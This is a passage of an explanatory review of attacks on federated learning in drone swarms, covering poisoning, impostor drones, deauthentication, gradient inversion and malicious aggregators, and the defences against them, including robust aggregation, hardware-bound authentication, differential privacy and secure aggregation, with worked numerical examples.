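| Overall accuracy | 71.1% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Counterfeits detected | 52.9% | 36.4% | 35.2% |
| Marked counterfeits accepted as genuine | 63.7% | 87.8% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy fell by only about two points because the poisoned detector became more likely to classify any signal as genuine. About 60% of the signals were genuine, and the figures imply that the detector recognised roughly 91% of them, up from 83%. This gain offset most of the accuracy lost by missing more counterfeits. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would see little sign of a problem.

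In the last column, each drone's influence depends on the accuracy it reports for itself, and the malicious drones exaggerated theirs. Jedrzejczak and colleagues did not test malicious drones that reported truthfully, so it is unclear how much the exaggeration added to the attack's effect. The reputation scores in *AirFed* have a similar weakness.

Even the honest version of the detector was poor, accepting nearly two thirds of the marked counterfeits. The data also came from a single receiver and were divided among the simulated drones. Real drones would have different receivers and surroundings, which could make a malicious update harder to tell from an unusual honest one.

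### Poisoning on a flight testbed

*Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms* (Kostage, Adepu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on AERPAW, a US research platform for drones and wireless networks. Two to five mobile nodes, standing in for drones, trained a model to recognise attacks on a network, and a fixed node on the ground combined their updates for up to three rounds. One mobile node was malicious. The flights were emulated, so the experiment tested the training software under realistic computing loads but not in the air.

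The attacker in this study has limited access to one drone's files and does not know how the model works. The researchers tested two kinds of corruption:

- **Label flipping** changes the answers attached to the training examples, so that an attack may carry the label "normal".
- **Feature noise** leaves the labels alone and adds random errors to the measurements.

The attacks corrupted 33% or 66% of the data, apparently the malicious node's own. One defence was differential privacy, which limits how much any example can change the model and adds random noise. The other was adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. The table shows accuracy under feature noise on two public collections of network traffic. Without poisoning or defences, the model's accuracy was 93.2% on CICIoT and 91.2% on IoTBotNet.

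| Defence | CICIoT, 33% corrupted | CICIoT, 66% corrupted | IoTBotNet, 33% corrupted | IoTBotNet, 66% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 76.5% | 72.5% | 81.1% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.8% | 81.9% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Both | 91.1% | 71.6% | 79.5% | 67.7% |

Every defended model was less accurate than the clean one, by between 2 and 65 points. In the worst case, the detector caught only 8% of attacks. The tables do not include the accuracy of a poisoned model without defences, so readers cannot calculate how much accuracy the defences recovered. The defences may have caused part of the loss, because the noise added for differential privacy makes learning harder.

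The paper's summary attributes the best result, 91.1%, to adversarial training, but the results table gives that figure for adversarial training combined with differential privacy. Adversarial training alone reached 85.8% in the same test. It was still the more dependable choice, because adding differential privacy lowered accuracy in the other three tests.

For label flipping, Kostage and colleagues present results only for IoTBotNet, as curves over the three rounds. Adversarial training again did best, but the results were worse than for feature noise. This makes sense because label flipping trains the model on wrong answers, while feature noise distorts the inputs but leaves the labels correct.

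### Why one bad drone matters more in a small swarm

One malicious node among two to five is a large share, and assuming such a share would be unrealistic for a network of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues use Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, as an example. It has about a billion installations, so the common assumption in poisoning studies that the attacker controls a quarter of the participants would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a realistic limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for attackers who take over devices.

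The server in a phone network also picks only a small random group of phones for each round. The table compares such a network, at the 0.01% limit and with 50 phones per round, to a swarm of ten drones that all take part.

| | Phone network | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 billion | 10 |
| Malicious participants | 100,000 | 1 |
| Participants in each round | 50 | 10 |
| Rounds that include a malicious participant | About 1 in 200 | All |
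| Weight of one participant in a round, if all count equally | 2% | 10% |

An attacker would have to take over 100,000 phones to affect one round in 200, but could affect every round of the swarm's training by taking over a single drone. Choosing drones at random for each round would not help a swarm much. If five of the swarm's ten drones took part in each round, the malicious drone would miss half of the rounds on average but have twice the weight in the others.

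When a server averages updates from ten drones equally, one compromised drone can change the result by more than 10%. If nine drones return 1.0 for a parameter and the tenth returns 11.0, the average is 2.0, twice what the honest drones found, and a larger false value would move it further. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with plain averaging, a single device under an attacker's control can stop the model from learning as soon as the server selects it. Phone networks withstand this because the server rarely selects any given phone. In tests with small photographs, taking over 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%, and poisoning the data on 0.1% of devices lowered it to 85.1%. Robust aggregation limits the influence of any one update, but many systems do not use it.

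Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found that 11 offered no protection against poisoning. They also argue that researchers exaggerate the danger. In their example, a server picks ten of 100 participants at random each round, and an attacker would need to control about 70 of them to be 99% sure that at least four of those picked in a given round are malicious. In a ten-drone swarm where every drone takes part, controlling four would be enough. The chance that the server picks a particular participant five rounds in a row is one in 100,000, whereas a drone in such a swarm takes part in every round.

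Chen and colleagues found that under more realistic conditions, the success of attacks varied more between datasets and fluctuated during training. Some attacks also visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance, which would help an operator notice them. The tests combined random selection of participants with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable links. A swarm would have the last three but usually not random selection, so the results are only partly reassuring for swarms. *Defending the Edge* (2025) raises the same concern about groups of ten that all train in every round, because malicious participants make up a larger share of the updates and could overwhelm detection methods.

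Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider small federations safe. They mean federations of up to 100 banks, hospitals or similar institutions, which are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained computers. Breaking into these computers and keeping access throughout training would be difficult and risky. Each institution also pools data from many customers or patients, so a few bad records have little effect.

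A swarm has as few participants as these federations of institutions, but a stranger can find a drone that has crashed. Each drone also gets its data from its own sensors rather than from thousands of people. A single operator who maintains every drone and notices at once when one goes missing would have some of the institutions' protection. A group of farms or agencies that pool their drones' learning would have less, because no member controls all the drones.

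### Disconnected drones and an impostor

In July 2026, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues at Newcastle University tested two further risks, the forced disconnection of participants and the return of an impostor. Their paper, *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, describes experiments with small computers on a bench in place of drones. One group had ten Raspberry Pis with a desktop computer as aggregator, and the other had seven faster Nvidia Jetsons with an eighth as aggregator. Both groups trained for ten rounds to sort small photographs into ten classes.

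From round 5, the researchers cut off a growing share of the participants, up to 80% of the Raspberry Pis and 60% of the Jetsons. The aggregator carried on with whatever updates it received. The table shows accuracy after round 10.

| Computers | Data | Undisturbed | With disconnections | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | Even | 57.00% | 49.80% | 7.20 |
| Raspberry Pi | Uneven | 55.38% | 39.63% | 15.75 |
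| Jetson | Even | 73.40% | 71.10% | 2.30 |
| Jetson | Uneven | 76.27% | 68.41% | 7.86 |

Uneven data at least doubled the loss on both kinds of computer. When data is even, the remaining participants still have examples of every class and the shared model mainly loses variety, but when it is uneven, a class may almost disappear from training. On the Raspberry Pis with uneven data, the gap peaked at 18 points in round 8, and most of it remained two rounds later.

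Sabo and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on the Jetsons partly to their greater computing power. The comparison can't establish this because the two groups also differed in size and in how many participants were cut off. The Jetsons also scored 16 points higher when the data was evenly split and no one was cut off, so the two setups probably did not train in quite the same way.

The researchers leave repeated trials to later work, but one result suggests they are needed. The undisturbed Jetsons did almost three points better with uneven data than with even data, the reverse of what one would expect. If chance can produce a difference that large, it could also explain the 2.3-point loss in the table. It is much less likely to explain the 15.75-point loss.

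This way of disconnecting participants worked because the wireless network lacked a standard protection for the messages that manage Wi-Fi connections. Sabo and colleagues point out that small devices do not support this protection consistently. The protection would not stop a jammer from disconnecting participants, so the loss of accuracy is relevant even to swarms that use it.

In the second test, five Raspberry Pis trained over encrypted links, and each proved its identity with a secret key. The researchers gave a sixth computer a copy of one participant's key. The server refused this computer while the real device was connected, because it allows only one connection per key. Once the real device had disconnected, the server accepted the impostor and recorded no alarm. The impostor's connection looked like that of a participant reconnecting after losing its signal, which a swarm's aggregator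 has to allow.

The impostor received the shared model and contributed two updates. The model's error kept falling over the five rounds, and the study reports no harm from those updates. The test therefore shows that an impostor can join the training but not that it can sabotage it, although the poisoning experiments suggest what a malicious participant could do. Sabo and colleagues also assumed that the key had already been stolen, for example from a crashed drone or by an insider, and did not measure how hard it would be to steal. They reported the weakness to the software's developers before submitting the paper. One possible remedy is device attestation, in which a machine proves that it is the original hardware.

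Bench computers are a fair substitute for drones in the impostor test, since a server checks a key the same way whether or not the device is flying. They are a weaker substitute in the disconnection test, because an attacker in the field would have to stay within radio range of a moving swarm, and ordinary signal losses would add to the deliberate ones.

### Losing the one drone that knows a rare class

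Cutting off a few well-chosen participants can do damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Sabo and colleagues removed two Raspberry Pis, each of which held the most images of a particular class. One had 2,811 of the 5,000 training images in its class, and the other had 3,409. Together the two devices held about 31% of all the data.

Without them, final accuracy was 3.61 points lower than the 56.09% reached with all ten participants. Training also slowed. The full group passed 50% in round 4, while the reduced group was at 49.08% in round 7. Sabo and colleagues conclude that this does more harm than losing the same amount of data at random, but they give no figures for a random loss of that size. The reported accuracy covers all ten classes together, so it does not show how the model did on the two affected ones.

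That second figure would matter most to a swarm. If 1% of the images in a test show a fire, a model that never recognises a fire can still score 99%. Suppose only the forest drone has seen a fire when an attacker cuts its link. The lake and town drones go on training, their updates arrive on time, and the shared model may become more accurate on everything they see. The drones cannot detect that the model has not learned to recognise fires unless somebody tests it on images of fires.

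The attacker would have to know or guess which drone has the rare examples. A swarm that trained before flight is less exposed, because every drone's model already includes what the engineers could teach it about fires. But cutting the forest drone's link would still leave the forest unobserved.

### Private data inferred from updates

Keeping recordings on board a drone doesn't protect them if someone can reconstruct them from the updates it shares. Each update combines the effects of the examples the drone trained on, so it contains some information about them. In some neural networks, the change that a single image causes in the first layer is a scaled copy of that image.

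In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report that an observer who only read a participant's update recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs used to compute it, along with their labels, in batches of up to 128. The attack requires the participant to send its update after a single training step. It also requires the network's first layer to be fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the entire input.

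Small networks for sensor readings are more exposed to this attack than image detectors, because they often start with a fully connected layer and image detectors usually do not. The GPS detector of Jedrzejczak and colleagues starts with one. Federated averaging gives some protection, because drones take many training steps before they send anything, and the drones in that study make three passes through their data before each exchange. The attack also works on tables of numbers, and it recovered a complete batch of 64 records.

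The evidence on image detectors is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct photographs from the updates of three detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR). The tests favoured the attacker, who knew the labels and had updates computed from a single image. Even so, under normal training all three attempts produced noise or at most a hint of the overall colour.

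Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to normalisation, the step in which a network rescales its internal values. If the scale depends on the image being processed, it is harder to reconstruct that image from the update. When they fixed the scale in advance, faint structure became visible in images reconstructed from YOLOv8-nano's updates, but not from those of the other two models. Developers do not normally train YOLOv8 that way. Of the modern image classifiers tested at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch prevented this.

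The study is limited because each test used a single target image and the attacker had no separate model of what typical images look like. Such a model can make reconstruction much more effective. Even if an observer cannot reconstruct an image from an update, they may still be able to tell whether a particular image was in the training data, or what kind of scenes a drone has been filming. In *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) also conclude that these attacks pose a limited threat to practical systems.

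The uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model parameters might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project was not extended. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that somebody assesses the specific risks. Valadi and colleagues' tests used images, so they do not cover the tables of patient data used in the pilot.

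For drones, the risk depends on which part of the model they train. DroneFL's drones train only on bounding boxes and their own motion, so an observer might learn something about where the vehicles went but could not recover a photograph. Drones that train a complete detector on footage of a town could leak more, and the results for the three detectors are the most relevant evidence for that case.

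### A compromised aggregator

The aggregator is the most valuable machine for an attacker to control, because it receives every update and sends every shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an insider with enough access to control a large share of participants could probably control the server too. In a swarm run from one ground station, the same operator may hold the keys to all the drones and the aggregator.

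*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes an honest-but-curious aggregator, which follows the rules but tries to extract private data from the updates, from a malicious one, which also alters the model to make the updates reveal more. Valadi and colleagues tested only the honest-but-curious kind. In the active version of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, the attacker, who also controls the model, recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred examples.

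Altering the model leaves traces. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each participant run statistical checks on the parameters it receives before training, and argues that these checks make this kind of tampering a minor threat in practice. A drone that detected tampering could refuse to train and keep its last trusted model. But the checks look for alterations designed to expose data. A malicious aggregator could instead send a model that performs badly on fires, and a drone without recordings of fires could not detect this.

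An attacker who poisons the model at the aggregator also avoids the dilution that limits a single malicious participant, because no honest updates are averaged in until the next round. In DroneFL such an attacker could do more damage, because the desktop computer that aggregates the updates also plans the drones' movements.

Peer-to-peer learning removes this central target but gives each drone some of the same access and influence. An attacker who captures any one drone can examine the updates of every drone in range. The captured drone's influence on its neighbours' models is limited by its weight in their averages, but any corruption can then spread from neighbour to neighbour.

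## Which defences work and what they cost

The simplest defence against false updates is to check which machine sent each one, since a false update harms the shared model only if an aggregator or a neighbouring drone accepts it. This check does not stop bad updates from a genuine drone that has learned from corrupted data, so a swarm that trains in flight also needs to combine updates in a way that limits the effect of a bad one.

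### Proof of identity

Sabo and colleagues could force their bench computers offline because the Wi-Fi network did not protect its management messages. Carbajal and Akbarfam (2026) tested this protection in *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks*. They attacked five network configurations, each with three ordinary Wi-Fi devices, and repeated every attack five times. Every device lost its connection in the three configurations without the protection, typically in less than 0.3 seconds, while no device lost its connection in the two that had it.

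The newest Wi-Fi security standard, WPA3, requires management frame protection, and its predecessor, WPA2, makes it optional, so many swarms could switch it on without new hardware. However, the tests did not include drones, and Carbajal and Akbarfam cite earlier work in which other kinds of attack still disrupted protected networks.

*Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) points out that anyone who finds a crashed drone may be able to copy a secret key stored in its memory. One remedy is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations in the chip. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), an operator enrols each drone once, before its first flight. The drone receives a challenge, feeds it to the circuit and corrects small variations in the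 response to get a stable secret. The ground station stores a value for checking that secret later. The drone can regenerate the secret when needed, so a copy of its memory is not enough to impersonate it.

Authentication with such circuits takes little computing. In *Fixing Drone Auth* (2026), it takes less than 1.5 milliseconds of computing on the drone and needs up to 54% less storage there than other schemes, though the network was simulated. *Drones Don’t Trust Blindly* (2026) reports a complete authentication cycle on Pixhawk 6C flight controllers, which is closer to real use. *HardSecUAV* (2025) moves the work to a separate security chip, which every drone would have to carry. *Secure and Decentralised Swarm Authentication Using Hardware Security Primitives* (Ahmad and Asli, 2026) proposes a scheme for swarms without a ground station. One drone challenges the others and judges their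 responses statistically, but Ahmad and Asli tested the scheme only in simulation.

Binding keys to hardware stops an attacker from copying them, but not from using a captured drone. If the drone still works, its chip will answer authentication challenges correctly, so the operator has to notice the loss and withdraw the drone's access.

Defenders may have little time to respond after a device drops out. In the attack by Sabo and colleagues, the impostor joined about 58 seconds later. They suggest comparing the training log with a record of the Wi-Fi traffic, which would show the attack that cut the device off. They also warn that reusing a key across missions lets an impostor return indefinitely. Issuing new keys before each flight would limit the damage and use almost no bandwidth.

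Attestation is a stronger check, in which a device gives a verifier evidence of its identity and the integrity of its software. The evidence has to be fresh, or an impostor could replay an old, valid answer. Attestation for a returning participant in federated learning is still only a proposal, which Sabo and colleagues leave to future work.

Related checks already run on drone software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) tested a monitor that recognised all three kinds of malicious command in its case studies. On two emulated autopilots, the monitor added about 14 MB of memory use and 0.25 milliseconds of delay. The layer beneath it, which isolates the flight software from the network, added more of both. Together, the monitor and this layer raised memory use from 39 to 85 MB on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and delay from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds on PX4, another autopilot.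 *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the load by making quick partial checks on the vehicle and leaving the complete check to a remote computer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that the checks stay within the time limits of robotic vehicle autopilots.

The evidence for these defences comes from very different settings:

| Where the researchers tested it | Defence |
|---|---|
| Drone flight controllers or vehicle autopilots | The authentication cycle in *Drones Don’t Trust Blindly*; the software checks in *ARTO* |
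| Emulation or simulation | The command monitor; authentication without a central authority |
| Ordinary Wi-Fi devices | Protected management messages |
| Not yet tested | Proof that a participant returning to federated learning is the same device |

Checking a whole swarm is also difficult because drones move in and out of contact during the check. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists several protocols for this, including one designed for networks whose layout changes quickly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists lightweight attestation for drone fleets as a direction for future research.

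### Limiting what one update can do

A drone can pass every identity check and still send a harmful update, for example because someone has tampered with its training data. Robust aggregation limits the influence of such an update. Three common rules replace the plain average:

- **Median.** For each parameter, the aggregator sorts the drones' values and takes the middle one.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, it discards the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest.
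- **Krum.** It measures how far each complete update lies from the others and keeps the one that is closest to its nearest neighbours.

Suppose five drones return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9 for a parameter. The average is 2.6, far from what four of the drones returned. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is 1.03.

Krum requires an assumed number of malicious drones, *f*. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 closest other updates, where *n* is the number of drones. If five drones send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9, and *f* = 1, each score uses the two closest updates. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the update of 9 scores 7.9² + 8² = 126.41. Krum keeps an update with the lowest score, so the result is 1.0.

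Now suppose the fifth drone is honest and reports 3 because it alone has seen a fire. The table shows the result of each rule in both cases. The last row shows a gentler method, which reduces any update above a maximum size, here 2, to that maximum before averaging.

| Rule | Fifth drone malicious, reports 9 | Fifth drone honest, reports 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
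| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of capped updates | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the same answer whether the fifth drone is lying or has found something rare. All three throw away what it learned about the fire. Capping keeps some of it, but also lets through some of the attack. Capping, usually called clipping, is the basis of two of the rules compared in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025). ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may behave in any way at all.)

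The median and the trimmed mean need at least 2*f* + 1 drones to withstand *f* malicious ones, so that honest drones are in the majority. Krum's formal guarantee requires at least 2*f* + 3, according to *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026).

| Malicious drones | Median or trimmed mean needs | Krum needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 drones | 5 drones |
| 2 | 5 drones | 7 drones |
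| 3 | 7 drones | 9 drones |

That study also shows that with only four participants, one of them malicious, Krum can still calculate a result but loses its guarantee. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, which is also what a trimmed mean gives after dropping the highest and lowest values, so the two methods give the same result.

The number of malicious drones a defence can withstand depends on how many updates arrive. Under Krum, ten drones can withstand three malicious ones, but if radio trouble or jamming keeps five honest drones out of a round, the remaining five can withstand only one. In peer-to-peer learning, each drone combines even fewer updates. When the lake drone can reach only the town drone, it has just its own value and the town drone's. The median of two values is their average, so using the median gives no more protection than averaging.

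Uneven data weakens the rules further. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) notes that Krum assumes evenly divided data and performs much worse without it, and that a later refinement still rejects legitimate updates. When honest drones disagree, a single drone can have more influence over the median than over an average of capped updates. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) provides the mathematics. Suppose every update is capped between −1 and 1, two drones over the city return −1, and two over the forest return 1. The median is then whatever the fifth drone returns. If that drone changes its update from −1 to 1, the median moves by 2, but the average moves by only 0.4.

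FLTrust gives the aggregator a small set of trusted data. The aggregator calculates its own update from that data and gives more weight to drones whose updates point in a similar direction. If the trusted data includes fires, the forest drone's update should pass. But the operator has to collect and label the right examples before the flight, and an update about something missing from the trusted data may lose influence.

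Robust aggregation takes little computation. With ten drones, Krum compares 45 pairs of updates, which even a cheap computer can do easily for a model of 500,000 parameters. But Krum loses accuracy and wastes bandwidth because it keeps one drone's update and discards the training that all the others did in that round. Multi-Krum, which *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes, wastes less because it averages several of the best-scoring updates.

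Defences that take a median or score individual updates need more bandwidth in swarms that would otherwise combine updates on the way to the aggregator. The relay schedule of Hoang and colleagues cut traffic by up to 71% because each drone added its update to a running sum. These defences can't work from the sum alone, so the drones would have to relay every update separately and would lose that saving.

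Engineers who work on drones still treat defence against poisoning as an open problem. In 2026 the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society invited proposals for poisoning-resistant federated learning on drones and other aircraft, offering up to $25,000 per selected project. Among other things, it asked for ways to validate updates and measures of how well a system holds up under poisoned inputs. The society's own software for drone fleets combines updates by federated averaging.

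### An intrusion detector trained across the swarm

Drones can also defend themselves by jointly training a model to recognise attacks in their network traffic. In *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation*, Alruwaili and Tunc used five Raspberry Pi computers as stand-ins for drones and a laptop as the aggregator. Using real traffic from small DJI Tello drones, the detector had to distinguish normal traffic from two kinds of flooding attack and from interception of the link to the ground station.

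The detector reached about 98.6% accuracy by the sixth of ten rounds, while a larger model trained in the usual federated way reached about 97%. The detector also used about 70% less communication and 29% less processor time than the larger model. Each drone sent about 250 KB and received the same amount over the whole run. Traffic for all five drones would take 20 seconds on a shared link of one megabit a second, which is far less bandwidth than an image detector would need.

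The result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers divided the test data almost evenly among the drones and left out kinds of attack with very few examples. In a real swarm, one drone may face an attack that the others never see.

The detector could also raise many false alarms. The recordings contain about 2.8 million samples from 24 hours, or 32 a second. If normal traffic arrived at that rate and the detector misjudged 1.4% of it, it would raise about 27 false alarms a minute. A swarm could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this would slow its response.

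The training in the air may have added very little. After each round, the aggregator corrected the shared model using a teacher model that the researchers had already trained on a separate fifth of the data. The teacher alone reached about 98%. Engineers could probably have used it to train a small detector on the ground and loaded that detector onto the drones before take-off, with no updates in flight.

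Poisoning could make the detector itself a weakness. Alruwaili and Tunc simply average the updates, so one malicious drone among five has a fifth of the influence, and they did not test such a drone. The teacher's correction might repair general damage, but it would be much less likely to remove a backdoor, because the aggregator's own traffic would probably not contain its trigger. In the GPS experiment of Jedrzejczak and colleagues, a fault of that kind hardly changed overall accuracy.

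Robust aggregation is a problematic defence here because the drone under attack may have the only useful examples. In an earlier simulation of 50 drones, Ceviz, Sadioglu and colleagues (2023, *A Novel Federated Learning-Based IDS for Enhancing UAVs Privacy and Security*) trained detectors for attacks on message routing. For an attack in which malicious drones attract messages and drop them, accuracy was 99.3% when a quarter of the drones were malicious but 65.0% when only 5% were, which shows how much the detector depends on examples of the attack.

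Ceviz and colleagues improved the second figure to 79.8% by favouring the drones that detected attacks best. This also kept traffic to 3.3 MB, compared with 4.5 MB for collecting all the data centrally. If the favoured group was the best 20%, as in the paper's example, training with all 50 drones would have taken 16.7 MB, almost four times as much as central collection. They concede that false data could mislead the training. Favouring the best performers would also help an attacker who could make a malicious drone look like one of them.

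The opposite approach gives less weight to drones whose data changes suddenly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *FIDSUS* by measuring how far the features each drone extracts shift between rounds. They report accuracy 4% to 34% higher than other federated methods, but they tested on general network-traffic datasets that did not come from drones. Alruwaili and Tunc object that a sudden change can be a valid sign of a new attack, so giving it less weight may delay detection.

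If a poisoned model gets into service, investigators may have to identify it afterwards. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* describes FIRA, a tool that analyses a crash to determine whether a poisoned model caused it. The researchers prepared the work for a security conference in August 2026.

### Changing the network under attack

Some attacks do not touch the model at all and simply try to cut the swarm's communications. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Adaptive Defense*, trained drones to respond by changing the network. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who flew swarms in woodland.) Each drone's policy can choose among three measures:

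- **Switching leader**, so that another drone receives commands from the ground station.
- **Rerouting**, so that messages reach a drone through a different relay.
- **Changing frequency**, which moves the whole swarm and the ground station to another of five channels.

Each measure takes one second and needs no extra hardware. In the simulation, five drones patrolled in a circle while an attacker either overloaded a drone with requests or jammed a link. The drones learned by trial and error. After every 20 practice runs, they shared the early layers of their policies through an aggregator. Each drone kept its own output layers, which can adapt to its role.

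The hardest opponent chose whichever target would let it do the most damage and changed targets as the swarm responded. When this attacker jammed links, the drones stayed connected 93.7% of the time, against 79.1% for the best of four other methods. That method, which also used learned policies, took 11.8 seconds to recover, and these drones recovered sooner. They also used 10.9% less energy, probably because drones that lose contact drift out of formation and must fly further to return.

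Shared learning made no such difference against simpler attacks. The same rival method did as well as shared learning when the attacker picked links at random, and slightly better when the attacker targeted individual drones. The paper's headline gain of 34.6% is over the weakest method in the test with attacks on individual drones.

The drones needed about 500 training episodes of 50 steps each before their performance levelled off. If a step lasts one second, that is almost seven hours of training with an attacker present. This training should be done in a simulator before flight. The trained policies could then defend even a swarm that sends no model updates.

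The simulation makes the defence look easier than it would be in the field. All the simulated drones change frequency together, but a real drone that missed the instruction would stay on the old channel. A jammer strong enough to cover all five channels would leave the swarm with no clear channel to switch to. The paper leaves attackers that learn from the swarm's responses for future work.

The method also assumes a trustworthy ground station and honest drones. The aggregator weights each drone's policy by the average reward it reports. If four drones each report 20 and a malicious one claims 80, the malicious drone gets half of the total weight. An aggregator could avoid this by calculating the reward itself from observable data, such as which drones are connected, or by weighting every drone equally.

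### Hiding the updates

Swarms have two main ways to keep anyone from reconstructing private data from an update. The first is differential privacy, in which each drone adds random noise to its update. This needs no extra bandwidth, but the noise makes the model less accurate, especially in small swarms. If every participant adds noise with a typical size of 1 to a parameter, averaging a thousand phones' updates leaves noise of about 0.03, while averaging ten drones' updates leaves about 0.32. The four similar updates in the earlier example differed by at most 0.2, so noise of 0.32 would hide their differences.

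Adding differential privacy to another defence also lowered the accuracy of intrusion detectors in three of four tests on the flight testbed. Alruwaili and Tunc warn that the added noise can make training less stable and hide rare but important patterns. Federated learning is meant to share such patterns with the whole swarm when only one drone has seen them.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates without making the result less accurate. In one common form, each pair of drones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel when the aggregator adds up the updates.

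The three drones from the first example have weighted contributions of 0.4 (lake), 0.6 (town) and 0.6 (forest), which add up to 1.6. Suppose the lake and town drones agree on the number 7, the lake and forest drones on 3, and the town and forest drones on 5.

| Drone | Contribution | Masks | What the aggregator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0.4 | + 7 + 3 | 10.4 |
| Town | 0.6 | − 7 + 5 | −1.4 |
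| Forest | 0.6 | − 3 − 5 | −7.4 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Masking lets the aggregator compute the correct total while learning nothing useful about any one drone. The drones have to exchange extra messages to agree on the masks, and the total is wrong if one of them drops out. If the forest drone's message fails to arrive, the sum is 9.0 instead of 1.0, because the masks that drone shared with the others no longer cancel. The remaining drones then have to help the aggregator remove those masks, which takes more messages when the links are already failing.

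Secure aggregation also conflicts with robust aggregation, because hiding honest drones' updates from the aggregator hides malicious ones too. The median of the masked updates 10.4, −1.4 and −7.4 is −1.4, which is meaningless. If the forest drone had sent a wildly false update, the aggregator would have seen another random-looking number and added it in.

Noise conflicts with robust aggregation for a different reason. If the aggregator adds the noise, the amount needed depends on how far one drone could move the result. With ten drones and capped updates, one drone could in the worst case move the median ten times as far as it could move the average, so protecting the median to the same standard would take ten times as much noise.

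Researchers are trying to combine privacy with protection against malicious updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) builds Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust into a scheme that keeps updates private and lets participants verify the result. Comparing updates without revealing them takes more computing than comparing them openly.

Whether a swarm needs to hide updates from the aggregator as well as reject bad ones depends largely on who owns it. An operator who runs all the drones and the ground station has little reason to hide updates from that station. Encrypting the radio links would keep outsiders from reading them, and the aggregator could still inspect each update and reject a bad one. Neighbouring farms that use their drones to train a shared model have reason to hide their data from one another and to distrust one another's updates, so they would need both defences.
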